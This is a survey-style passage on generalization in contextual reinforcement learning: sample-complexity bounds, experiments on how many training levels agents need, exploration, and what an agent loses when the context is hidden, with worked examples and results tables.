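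*When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) shows that assuming the MDPs are close to one another is useful only if they are very close. Suppose the total reward in an episode is at most 1, and that two MDPs have the same transitions but rewards that differ by up to $\xi$ per step. Then the return of any policy differs by at most $\xi H$ between them, where $H$ is the horizon. With a horizon of 100 and $\xi = 0.001$, the difference is at most 0.1, so a good policy for one MDP is a decent policy for the other. With $\xi = 0.01$, the bound is 1, which is as large as the maximum return, so it no longer guarantees this.

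Malik and colleagues construct families of this second kind in which each MDP is easy to solve and one policy is optimal from the starting state in all of them. Even so, finding a policy that does nearly as well on average can take exponentially many queries. They get an efficient algorithm by assuming that the shared policy is nearly optimal from every state and that all the MDPs have the same deterministic transitions.

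## How many training contexts does an agent need?

If the training and test contexts are drawn at random from the same distribution, the training return is an estimate of the expected return. Choosing the number of training contexts is then a bit like choosing how many people to interview for an opinion poll, except that the agent sees the sample first and then picks a policy that did well on it.

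### A bound from random sampling

Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be independent draws from $p(c)$. Assume that every return lies between 0 and 1 and that the experimenter can measure $J(\pi; c_i)$ exactly. The training return is

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi; c_i).$$

For a policy chosen before the draw, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading sample:

$$\Pr\big(|J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J(\pi)| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

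A trained policy doesn't meet that condition, because the agent chose it for its results on these very contexts. Among enough candidates, some will look good by luck. The usual remedy is to require that the sample mislead about none of them. If the agent chooses from a finite set $\Pi$, the chance that at least one policy is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $|\Pi|$ times the chance for a single policy. Setting $2|\Pi|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

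$$|J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{2n}} \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ at once.}$$

This is called a uniform-convergence bound. Since it covers every policy in $\Pi$, it holds however the agent makes its choice.

If $\log|\Pi| = 20$ (about 485 million policies) and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound with 200 training contexts is about 0.24, so an agent that averages 0.9 in training could average as little as 0.66 on new contexts. With 10,000 contexts, the bound is about 0.03. Halving the bound takes four times as many contexts, but doubling the number of policies barely changes it.

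For neural networks, these numbers are only a guide. A network with a million 32-bit weights has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so $\log|\Pi|$ is about 22 million, and the bound is uninformative until $n$ exceeds 11 million. Real gaps are usually far smaller, because many settings give nearly the same policy and training reaches only some of them. Experimenters also estimate returns from a limited number of episodes, which adds an error that the bound does not include.

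### A guarantee for cancer treatment

Xie and colleagues prove a similar result for history-dependent policies, which their cancer model needs because the doctor can't see the patient's context. They consider the policy with the highest average return on $n$ sampled patients and ask how far it can fall short of the best policy for the whole population. If the possible observations and actions are finite in number, the shortfall is at most of order

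$$H\bar r\,\sqrt{\frac{|A|\,G\,\log(Hn)}{n}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the largest reward per step and $G$ is the number of different histories the doctor could face. Unfortunately, $G$ grows exponentially with the horizon. Even if each blood test could only read "high" or "low", 65 visits with two treatment options would allow about $9 \times 10^{38}$ histories.

Their other theorem avoids this by assuming that similar patients give similar returns under every policy. If the context consists of $d$ numbers, the error then shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/2}$ for $d \le 2$ and as $n^{-1/d}$ for larger $d$. The context in the cancer model consists of four numbers, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many patients.

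Xie and colleagues use these results to justify training on as many simulated patients as necessary, rather than on the 17 in the pilot trial, provided that the simulated population is broad enough to include the patients of interest. The qualitative argument is reasonable, but it can't be used to calculate how many patients are needed, because the theorem contains an unspecified constant. The smoothness assumption also may not hold. Xie and colleagues derive it for models in which a small change in the context slightly changes the probabilities of the starting and next states. Their tumour equations are deterministic, so two patients with slightly different cell counts start in different states with certainty, and the derivation doesn't apply.

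### The cost of finding a good policy

With enough contexts, the training return is reliable, but the agent still has to find a policy that does well on them. Malik and colleagues construct families of MDPs in which this can be the harder part, even if the learner can sample as many MDPs as it likes and try any action in any state without first having to reach it. The states form a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state. Each MDP has a good path that is easy to find, but the path that works in all of them could be any of $|A|^H$. With two actions and 50 steps, that is about $10^{15}$ paths. Using training only to speed up later learning in a new MDP doesn't avoid the problem, because useful preparation can take just as long.

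Their efficient algorithm, which relies on shared deterministic transitions and a shared policy that is nearly optimal from every state, builds a plan one action at a time:

1. It samples $n$ MDPs and plays the actions chosen so far, which lead to the same state in each.
2. It tries every available action and estimates how much reward the best continuation would earn in each MDP.
3. It averages the estimates for each action over the $n$ MDPs and adds the best action to the plan.

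Averaging makes sense here because the same continuation is nearly best in every MDP. If each MDP needed a different one, an action could look excellent on average even though no single plan could follow it up well. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return with probability $1-\delta$, the algorithm needs

$$n = \frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2H|A|}{\delta}$$

If the shared policy is exactly optimal and the estimates are exact, the number of MDPs at each step is about 67,000 for 10 steps, two actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. This number doesn't depend on how many states there are. Malik and colleagues describe the setting as a toy one, and few practical problems have identical deterministic transitions in every context.

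Ye and colleagues drop these assumptions and look for the single policy that performs best on average. Their algorithm needs on the order of $\log \mathcal{N} / \varepsilon^2$ sampled MDPs, where $\mathcal{N}$ is the number of representative policies needed for every policy to be close to one of them. Solving the uniform-convergence bound for $n$ gives almost the same expression, with $|\Pi|$ in place of $\mathcal{N}$. For a smooth family of policies with $d$ adjustable parameters, $\log \mathcal{N}$ is roughly proportional to $d$. The resulting bound is far smaller than one that counts every setting of the weights, but it is still large for a network with millions of weights.

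Ye and colleagues also study how much training helps if the agent can keep learning for $K$ episodes in one test context. During training, their method collects a small set of policies that includes a good one for nearly every sampled MDP, and records a predicted return for each policy. In the test context, it tries the policy with the highest predicted return and discards it if the actual returns are too low.

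The regret of this method grows roughly as $\sqrt{CK}$, where $C$ is the smallest number of MDPs that together account for nearly all of the probability. Learning from scratch in an MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps has regret of about $\sqrt{SAHK}$. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10 steps and $C = 20$, the regret from scratch is about 70 times as large, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The method also needs a training phase with on the order of $CK$ sampled MDPs.

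This advantage need not last. Ye and colleagues construct a family of problems in which even exact knowledge of $p(c)$ reduces the regret by at most a factor of 16 once $K$ is large enough. The agent's knowledge from training is fixed, but it keeps gathering experience in the test context and eventually learns far more from that. Training on many contexts therefore helps most when the agent has little time to learn in the new one.

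### Experiments that vary the number of levels

Video games with computer-generated levels make it possible to measure the effect of $n$ directly. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* introduced one such game, CoinRun, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. As in Procgen, the context is the level seed. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about two million. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, and the researchers repeated everything five times with new training sets. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by a three-layer network and a deeper one.

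| Training levels | Three-layer, training | Three-layer, test | Deeper, training | Deeper, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 CoinRun levels, the three-layer network and the deeper network both solve nearly all of those levels but only two-thirds of new ones. Training on more levels helps both, but the deeper network does slightly better on new levels after training on 2,000 levels than the three-layer network does with an unlimited supply. The number of levels an agent needs therefore depends on its network.

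The deeper network's results also show that the bound is only a rough guide. At 500 levels the network's gap is 19 percentage points, more than the 15 that the bound allows for $\log|\Pi| = 20$, so its set of policies must be larger than that value assumes. At 16,000 levels the gap is 0.3 points, below the 2.7 that the same calculation allows.

Agents needed far more contexts for a maze game in the same paper. The gap was still 12 points with 16,000 training mazes, and it took 64,000 to bring it below one. Adding levels can also improve an agent's performance on the training levels themselves. In a harder version of CoinRun with many coins per level, the training return fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with about 410,000. The paper attributes the rise to agents learning skills on easier levels that help them on harder ones.

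*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse et al., 2019) extended the experiment to the 16 Procgen games. Agents trained for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. They overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels.

Most later work on Procgen uses a fixed number of levels instead of repeating this compute-heavy experiment. Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 levels at the hard setting, or 200 at the easy setting with 25 million steps. They chose 500 because it is near the point where generalization begins to appear, so the recommended numbers are meant to make the test difficult, not to estimate how many levels are enough.

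In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues had the agent play the same levels in a fixed order, moving on only after it completed each one. The agent became competent on the first several levels of most games but rarely got past the twentieth. When they then shuffled the levels, they found that it had learned almost nothing that worked on other levels. An agent that plays for a long time may therefore still have seen very few contexts.

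Scores on new levels also need a baseline, because a score no better than random play can look like partial generalization. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) compared agents trained on 200 levels with a random policy. In the game Heist, the trained agents averaged 2.88 on new levels after 8 million steps, while random play averaged 3.15. Training for 25 million steps raised the agents' score on the training levels to 6.94, about twice that of random play, but did not improve their score on new levels.

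Test scores also depend on how the agent chooses actions from its policy. In Miner, agents scored 5.93 on new levels when they sampled actions from the policy's probabilities, but 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. Random play scored 1.17. Curves from papers that use different rules for choosing actions are therefore hard to compare.

### Newer results

*Stack more levels* (Arimura, Li and Togelius, 2026) reports a similar experiment with Super Mario Bros. Three kinds of agent learned to play using PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. All three earned rewards for progress and winning, and two also earned rewards for killing enemies or collecting items. The table shows the share of 1,000 new levels that each agent won.

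| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 20.2% |
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.0% | 82.3% | 75.1% |
| 50,000 | 64.8% | 68.0% | 85.5% |

Increasing the number of training levels from 100 to 10,000 helped every agent a lot. Beyond that, the runner barely improved, the collector kept improving and the killer got worse. Arimura and colleagues suggest that the killer got too little practice on each level, because all agents trained for the same total number of steps and those with 50,000 levels visited each one less often. They didn't test this by training for longer.

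The win rates are also higher than the agents' chances of winning on a single try, because each agent had ten tries at a level and needed to win only once. An agent with a 20% chance of winning each try would have an 89% chance of winning at least once in ten. The results are good evidence that training on more levels helps, but they don't show that the agents play new levels reliably.

Training on more contexts also helps outside games. *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) treats a robot's body as the context and trains one policy on 25, 50, 75 or 100 bodies. The return on new bodies rose with the number of training bodies. On sloping ground, the return rose faster with the paper's method than with the method it extends, so the benefit of extra contexts can depend on the method.

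For language models, *Agent-World* (2026) reports that the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% without any of its training environments to 38.5% with 1,978. Most of the gain came from the first 500. In *RLVE* (2025), adding training environments also improved results on 50 held-out environments. Each of these environments can generate unlimited problems, so it resembles a whole game more than a single level, and the number of environments isn't comparable with the level counts above. *RLVE* argues that endless data from the same few environments does not replace variety.

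### What the agent sees within each context

The variety of levels matters too. An agent learns very little about new layouts from ten thousand levels that differ only in wall colour. Arimura and colleagues acknowledge that they varied the number of levels without measuring how diverse the levels were. The bounds above don't measure diversity either, though they account for it indirectly by assuming that the test contexts come from the same distribution as the training contexts.

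How much an agent learns from a set of contexts also depends on what it does in them. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, call a state *reachable* if some policy could encounter it during training. In their example, an agent has to walk to a goal in a building with four rooms, and the context sets the doorways, the goal, and the agent's starting position and direction. A test context with the same doorways and goal as a training context is reachable even if the starting position is new, because the agent could have walked there in training, but a test context with new doorways is unreachable because the agent can't move doorways.

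Exploration helps with reachable test contexts because a policy that acts optimally in every reachable state also acts optimally in these tests. But an agent that has found the best route from each training start has no reason to practise elsewhere, since this would not improve its training return.

Weltevrede and colleagues trained DQN on 40 starting situations. DQN stores its experience in a *replay buffer* and learns from random samples of it. In some runs the agent soon stopped taking random actions, and in others it reduced them gradually over all 500,000 training steps. More exploration made the buffer more varied. It hardly changed the training return, but it raised the return on 40 new reachable situations and on 40 with unfamiliar doorways.

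The benefit for unreachable contexts is more surprising. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a simple example in which the goal lies at the centre of a cross. In each of four training contexts, the agent starts at the tip of a different arm and the background is a different colour. An agent that takes only the best route might see red only when it should go down and blue only when it should go left. It can then earn a perfect training return by reacting to the colour, but this doesn't help it when the background is white. If it also visits the other arms in each context, it sees every colour with every correct action, so the colour no longer predicts which action is correct. PPO alone learned the four training contexts but often failed with a new colour.

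Explore-Go makes the agent visit more of these states. Each training episode begins with a random number of steps in which a separate policy explores and ignores the reward. The main agent then takes over, treats its current state as the start of the episode, and learns only from what happens next. A few training contexts can thus supply many starting states. There is no exploration phase at test time.

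In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) tested the method in the four-room building with 200 training contexts and 200 unreachable test contexts. The method improved the test return of both DQN and PPO, even though the exploration steps counted towards the training budget. It also helped in a 3D maze that the agent saw only from its own viewpoint.

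An agent can explore more and still generalize worse. Weltevrede and colleagues compared Explore-Go with a version of DQN that keeps exploring throughout training. That version visited a larger share of the possible states and actions but did worse in new contexts. DQN estimates an action's value partly from its own estimate for the next state. If the agent reaches a state and then just keeps exploring, it doesn't learn what good play from there would earn, so it trains on inaccurate targets. Explore-Go lets the main agent play on from the new state, and its value estimates were more accurate. The comparison suggests that accurate value estimates matter as well as coverage, though it doesn't fully separate the two.

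Explore-Go did much less well on Procgen. With 200 training levels, it made no clear difference in 11 of the 16 games, seemed to help in three and seemed to hurt in two. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect their exploring policy was too weak to find interesting new starting states. In the three games where Explore-Go seemed to help, other objects move by themselves, so the situation changes even if the agent hardly moves.

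### Validation contexts

An experimenter can also set some contexts aside and use them to choose between finished policies. This makes the uniform-convergence bound much more useful, because $\Pi$ then contains only the finished policies rather than every policy the network could represent. With ten candidates, 200 validation contexts and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 0.12, however many weights the networks have. The bound holds only if nobody used the validation contexts to produce the candidates.

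Usaratniwart and colleagues go further and use validation contexts to guide training. Their method is meant for cases where the owner of an environment will report a score but not reveal what happened, such as a company that lets an agent probe a copy of its network for weaknesses. The agent trains in a single simulated context, and an outer search adjusts its training reward by adding a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the state and the action. In each round, the search briefly trains a policy with each of 60 sets of weights and scores the policies by the original reward they earn in 25 validation contexts. The best policy becomes the starting point for the next round.

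The final test used 100 new contexts, in which physical properties such as mass or friction ranged from 0.1 to 3 times their normal values. The table compares the method with ordinary PPO in the single training context and with domain randomization trained directly on all 26 contexts.

| Task | One context | Domain randomization, 26 contexts | One training context and 25 validation contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
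| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

On these averages over five trials, 25 contexts that reveal only a score helped about as much as 25 contexts to practise in. But a full run of the search takes about 490 million training steps, compared with 50 million for domain randomization. It is also unclear how much the adjusted rewards contributed, because picking the best of 60 policies in every round would probably help even if the reward never changed.

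Reusing the same 25 validation contexts also weakens the bound. It is about 0.39 for 60 policies trained without those contexts, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. From the second round on, the bound no longer applies, because the validation scores have already influenced the policies. The search didn't use the 100 test contexts, so the returns in the table don't have this problem.

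## What does an agent lose in principle when the context is hidden?

An agent that has trained on many contexts can still do badly in a test episode if it can't see which context it is in. We can isolate this loss by assuming that the agent already knows every MDP in the family and the distribution $p(c)$, so it only has to learn which context applies in the current episode.

### Three kinds of policy

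A *context-aware policy* $\pi(a \mid s, c)$ receives the context as an input. A *history-dependent policy* $\pi(a \mid h_t)$ doesn't, but it can use everything that has happened so far in the episode, $h_t = (s_0, a_0, r_0, \dots, s_t)$. A *memoryless context-oblivious policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ uses the current state alone. (The state here includes the step number, since the best action can depend on how many steps remain.) If $V_{\text{aware}}$, $V_{\text{hist}}$ and $V_{\text{mem}}$ are the highest expected returns that policies of each kind can earn, then

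$$V_{\text{mem}} \le V_{\text{hist}} \le V_{\text{aware}}.$$

The first inequality holds because a history-dependent policy is free to ignore everything except the current state, so it can copy any memoryless policy. The second follows from

$$V_{\text{hist}} = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[J(\pi; c)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\max_{\pi} J(\pi; c)\big] = V_{\text{aware}}.$$

The average on the right is at least as high as the one on the left because it uses the best policy for each context instead of a single policy for all of them. A policy that sees the context can achieve the right-hand value without memory, because each context is an ordinary MDP, in which a policy needs only the current state.

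In the coin example, where each of 10 picks earns 1 if it equals the context, a context-aware policy earns 10. The best history-dependent policy guesses on the first pick and switches if the guess earns nothing, so it averages 9.5. A memoryless policy follows the same rule in both contexts, so each pick is right in only one of them and the policy averages 5.

The missing half point is the return lost while identifying the context, and it stays the same however long the episode lasts. The memoryless policy receives equally informative rewards but never identifies the context, so it loses half of the possible return at any horizon.

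*Stochastic Dynamic Optimization Under Ambiguity* (Steimle, 2019) calls $V_{\text{aware}} - V_{\text{mem}}$ the expected value of perfect information. This difference is 5 in the coin example, but an agent with memory would gain only 0.5 from seeing the context. Before deciding whether to add a sensor, an engineer should therefore check how much a policy with memory could achieve without it.

### Keeping track of a belief

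A history-dependent policy doesn't have to store the whole history. It can keep a belief $b_t(c)$, the probability of each context given what has happened so far. The first state gives $b_0(c) \propto p(c)\,\rho_c(s_0)$. After each step, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each context by how well that context predicted what happened, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

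$$b_{t+1}(c) = \frac{b_t(c)\; T_c(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\; P_c(r_t \mid s_t, a_t)}{\sum_{k} b_t(k)\; T_k(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\; P_k(r_t \mid s_t, a_t)}.$$

$P_c(r \mid s, a)$ is the probability of reward $r$ in context $c$, which allows for random rewards.

Suppose that in a noisy version of the coin example a correct pick pays 1 with probability 0.8 and a wrong pick pays 1 with probability 0.2. The agent picks 0 and receives a reward. Its belief in context 0 rises from 0.5 to

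$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8.$$

If it picks 0 again and receives another reward, the belief rises to $0.64/0.68 \approx 0.94$. If the second pick earns nothing, the belief falls back to 0.5.

The best policy here is to act as if the more likely context were the true one. Its total reward over 10 steps averages about 7.2, compared with 8 for a context-aware policy and 5 for a memoryless one. The agent therefore loses about 0.8 in reward on average by having to find out the context, up from 0.5 without noise.

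An agent can act optimally using only the current state $s_t$ and its belief $b_t$ about the context. The probability of each next state and reward is an average over contexts, weighted by the belief, so the rest of the history doesn't affect it. The next belief also depends only on the current belief and the next transition and reward. The pair $(s_t, b_t)$ therefore behaves like the state of an ordinary MDP, which has an optimal policy that uses only the current state.

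The order of events doesn't matter either, as Hwang and colleagues point out, because the belief is a product of probabilities. In the noisy game, six rewarded and two unrewarded picks of 0 lead to the same belief in any order. The order would matter if the context could change during the episode, because recent evidence would count for more.

### Paying for information

In both versions of the coin example, every pick is equally informative about the context, so the agent can choose the one with the higher expected reward. In other problems, the agent often has to give up some reward to learn more.

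Suppose the original, noiseless game reveals the rewards only at the end of the episode. An agent without the context can then only guess, so it averages 5 even with a perfect memory. Now add a third action, "look", which gives a reward of −2 and displays the context for one step. An agent with memory should look first and then make nine correct picks, for a return of 7. A policy that maximized only the next reward would never look, since a guess earns half a point on average. With $H$ steps, looking first earns $H - 3$ and guessing earns $H/2$ on average, so looking is worthwhile only if the episode has more than six steps. A memoryless policy still averages at most 5, because it can't use the context once it is no longer displayed.

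Getting information can also take time. In the Active T-Maze, a navigation problem that Hwang and colleagues use, the agent has to get the goal's location from an "oracle". The corridor is 200 to 600 steps long, so the agent also has to remember the location for a long time.

Information is worth gathering only if it might change what the agent does. Bordais and Raskin, in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, describe a game with a deck of three cards, either two 1s and a 2 or two 2s and a 1. The player draws cards, putting each one back, and then guesses which card is the duplicate. Suppose the player starts out 75% sure that it is the 2. Drawing a 2 raises this to about 86%, and drawing a 1 lowers it to 60%. Either way the player should guess 2, so a single draw doesn't improve the chance of winning. Two draws raise it from 75% to about 78%, because drawing two 1s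 would change the guess to 1.

### When hiding the context costs nothing

Hiding the context is harmless if one policy is best in every context. For example, if the same pushes were best for every pole length, the agent would not need to know the length.

Hiding the context is also harmless if the first observation reveals it. When a maze's full layout is visible at every step, a memoryless policy is enough. If the layout appears only at the start, the agent has to remember it.

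Sometimes the agent can infer the hidden context before it needs to use it. In one of Steimle's examples, there are two contexts, and the context determines the agent's route to a junction. At the junction the agent chooses between two actions, and the one that earns a reward of 1 also depends on the context. An agent that remembers its route always earns 1, just as if it could see the context. If the contexts are equally likely, a memoryless policy earns only 0.5 on average.

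In other problems the agent learns the context too late to use it. Suppose it has to choose between two doors on the first step, with 10 points behind one and a dead end behind the other. The context determines which is which, and both contexts are equally likely. The agent finds out the context only when it opens a door, so history-dependent and memoryless policies both average 5, while a context-aware policy earns 10. History also doesn't help if the agent's observations are equally likely in every context.

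Steimle also measured the differences on 2,800 small random problems. $V_{\text{mem}}$ was on average at most 0.46% below $V_{\text{aware}}$, and never more than about 5% below, so memory could have added very little. Steimle concludes that its benefits are "small at best", but large benefits were unlikely on these problems. The rewards were the same in every context, which rules out cases like the coin example, and any action could lead to any state, so a bad choice rarely did lasting harm. In practice, domain randomization often trains policies that can't see the context, and Biedenkapp warns that these tend to work well on average but less well in individual environments.

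Seeing the context also helps only if the agent knows what the context means. Ghosh and colleagues argue that an agent with limited training faces a partially observable problem even when it can see everything. In their example, an agent must identify the clothing in a picture. It sees the whole picture, but if the picture is unfamiliar, it may not know whether it shows a shirt or a coat. After a wrong guess it should try a different label, but a memoryless policy that always makes its most likely guess would repeat the mistake indefinitely.

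### Why planning is hard even with a known model

Even if the agent knows the whole family of MDPs, computing the best history-dependent policy can take impractically long. Chadès and colleagues prove this using a problem in which a player has a limited number of questions to find out which of several possible worlds is real. Each world becomes a context and each question an action. The best next question depends on the answers so far, so a plan must cover every possible sequence of answers.

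Finding the best history-dependent policy in a contextual MDP is *PSPACE-hard*, as is planning in a general POMDP over a fixed horizon. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory polynomial in the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve all such problems efficiently.

Steimle's exact algorithm took an average of 89 seconds, and in one case over 19 minutes, on problems with only two states, two actions, two contexts and five steps. These times exaggerate the difficulty somewhat, because the algorithm computes the best action for every possible starting belief. If the starting belief is known, a program could check the roughly 1,000 possible histories instead, but with 30 steps there would be about $10^{18}$ histories to check.

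Planning for a memoryless policy avoids this explosion but may reduce the return. Kwon and colleagues note that with $M$ contexts, the best memoryless policy is guaranteed to earn at least $1/M$ of what the best history-dependent policy earns. To prove this when rewards are never negative, let $J^*(c)$ be the highest return that any policy can earn in context $c$, and choose the context for which $p(c)\,J^*(c)$ is largest. A memoryless policy that is optimal there earns at least $p(c)\,J^*(c)$ on average, even if it earns nothing in the other contexts. Since $V_{\text{aware}}$ is the sum of $M$ such terms, the largest is at least $V_{\text{aware}}/M$, which is at least $V_{\text{hist}}/M$.

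The guarantee is weak when there are many contexts, but it can't be improved in general. In Steimle's junction example, which has two contexts, the memoryless policy earns exactly half as much as the history-dependent one.

Finding the best memoryless policy is still *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Steimle's proof uses a logic puzzle in which variables must be set to true or false so that they satisfy every clause on a list. An example of a clause is "A is true or B is false". Each variable becomes a state, its value becomes the action there, and each clause becomes a context. The agent sets the variables one at a time and succeeds if its choices satisfy the hidden clause. A policy that succeeds in every context is therefore a solution to the puzzle.

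Approximate methods can do much better than these worst-case results suggest. One method averages the MDPs into one and solves that, which treats the context as if it changed at random on every step. In Steimle's tests, the resulting policy earned on average 3.5% less than the best memoryless policy, and 52% less in the worst case. A method that works backwards from the last step and keeps a separate value for each context lost at most 1%. It isn't always optimal, because it weights the contexts by $p(c)$ in every state, even though reaching a particular state gives evidence about the context. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) adds coordinate ascent, which improves one part of a policy at a time while keeping the rest fixed.

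The time needed to compute a history-dependent policy depends heavily on the number of contexts. Kwon and colleagues cite a method that plans over a grid of beliefs, and its running time grows linearly with the number of states but exponentially with the number of contexts. Chadès and colleagues' results with a similar method fit this pattern. Their method took 19 seconds to reach a precise answer on a problem with 81 visible states and two contexts. On their finch problem, which has two visible states and four contexts, its estimates were still changing noticeably after half an hour.

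A fixed context does make planning easier for tasks with no time limit, such as eventually reaching a goal. For general POMDPs, no algorithm can approximate the best probability of success in all such tasks, but Bordais and Raskin give one that can when the hidden context is fixed. It works because evidence about a fixed context accumulates. A single observation can make the agent less certain, as when the card player draws a 1, but on average its uncertainty never increases. After enough informative steps, at least one context has probably become so unlikely that the algorithm can drop it and continue with a smaller family.

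One might expect planning to be easy when the contexts are easy to tell apart. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, show that it can still be hard. They assume a separation of $\delta$, which means that for every action in every state, the next-state probabilities in any two contexts differ by at least $\delta$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance of misidentifying the context after $n$ steps is then at most $M e^{-\delta^2 n/2}$. If the reward counts as part of the next state, the noisy coin game has $\delta = 0.6$, and this formula guarantees an error below 5% after 21 picks. (Seven are actually enough.)

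Chen and colleagues' algorithm plans the first $W$ steps, then picks the most likely context and follows the best policy for it. Planning those $W$ steps takes time roughly proportional to $(SA)^W$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. With 10 states, two actions and $W = 20$, $(SA)^W$ is about $10^{26}$. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic puzzles, no algorithm can do much better in general. Longer episodes can make an unknown family easier to learn, but they don't make this planning faster.

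## Does giving a neural policy the context help in practice?

In experiments, agents sometimes do worse when they see the context. The best policy that sees the context achieves at least as high a return as the best policy that doesn't, but a neural network starts with random weights on every input and has to learn which inputs to ignore.

### The CARL experiments

*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) raised the question that most later work addresses. It presents CARL, a library that adds contexts to 20 familiar environments, including cart-pole balancing, simulated walking robots, RNA design and Super Mario. Of CARL's 145 context features, such as gravity, friction and limb mass, 99% affect the dynamics and 4% affect the rewards. The experimenter chooses which features vary, how widely, and whether the agent sees them.

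Benjamins and colleagues first trained an agent in one context of Pendulum, where a motor has to swing up a rod and hold it upright. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. They then changed one feature at a time to between 0.1 and 2.2 times its normal value. Changing the range of starting angles hardly mattered, but the agent did poorly with many rod lengths and strengths of gravity.

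Next they trained one general agent on 64 pole lengths in CartPole without telling it the length, and a separate specialist for each length. The specialists earned at least 30 points more on average, and the general agent completed about 40% fewer episodes. The hidden context may not explain the whole gap, because each specialist also had only one pole length to learn.

A fairer test trains the same kind of agent with and without the context. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, the viscosity of the surroundings ranged from 1 to 2.5 times its normal value. Agents that received the context as extra inputs learned faster and more reliably and ended with higher returns. On Pendulum with varying rod lengths, the context made no clear difference on average. Agents that received it did better in some new contexts and much worse in others.

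The result also depended on which features varied together. When the pole length varied along with the time between decisions, seeing the context helped with long intervals. When it varied along with gravity, the agent without the context did much better. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the effects of gravity and length cancel out. The equation for Pendulum partly supports this. In each time step $\Delta t$, the angular velocity changes by

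$$\left(\frac{3g}{2l}\sin\theta + \frac{3}{ml^2}u\right)\Delta t,$$

where $g$ is gravity, $l$ and $m$ are the rod's length and mass, $\theta$ is its angle from upright and $u$ is the motor's push. Doubling both $g$ and $l$ leaves the first term unchanged, but it cuts the effect of the motor to a quarter. Even a perfect cancellation would explain only why the context is unnecessary, not why seeing it does harm.

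### Why an extra input can hurt

One reason is that the context changes how hard the network is to train. Benjamins and colleagues used an automatic search to tune the learning rate and two other settings on three tasks. In some cases, the search found good settings more often and more reliably when the agent did not see the context, and they could only speculate about why. An experiment that uses the same settings for agents with and without the context may therefore partly measure which agent those settings suit.

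Irrelevant features in the context can also hurt performance. Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, varied only the pole length in CartPole but added meaningless numbers to the context, which were all 1 in training and 0 in the test. An agent that received the context as extra inputs earned close to the maximum return without these numbers, but its return fell sharply when there were 20 of them. A likely explanation is that an input that always equals 1 acts as a constant in the network's first layer, and training does not necessarily bring its weight to zero, so changing the input to 0 disturbs every neuron that uses it. The test is harsh because the numbers never vary during training, but a long list of sensor readings could easily include some that behave this way.

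The same problem arises when a relevant feature's test value lies outside the training range. If a network has seen only pole lengths up to 0.75, its training doesn't determine how it should respond to a length of 1.0. An agent that doesn't receive the length may still see mostly familiar positions and speeds. Chapman and colleagues address this problem with their extrapolation method, which turns experience in a training context into artificial training data for nearby contexts.

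Sometimes the context adds little information. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) measures how much knowing the context would improve an ideal prediction of the next state, given the current state and action. In one example, a hidden wind pushes the agent around a small grid. If every wind were equally plausible at every position the agent visits, the measure would be 0.62. But an agent that has drifted to one side probably got there because of the wind, so its position already reveals much of the context. Taking this into account reduces the measure to 0.08.

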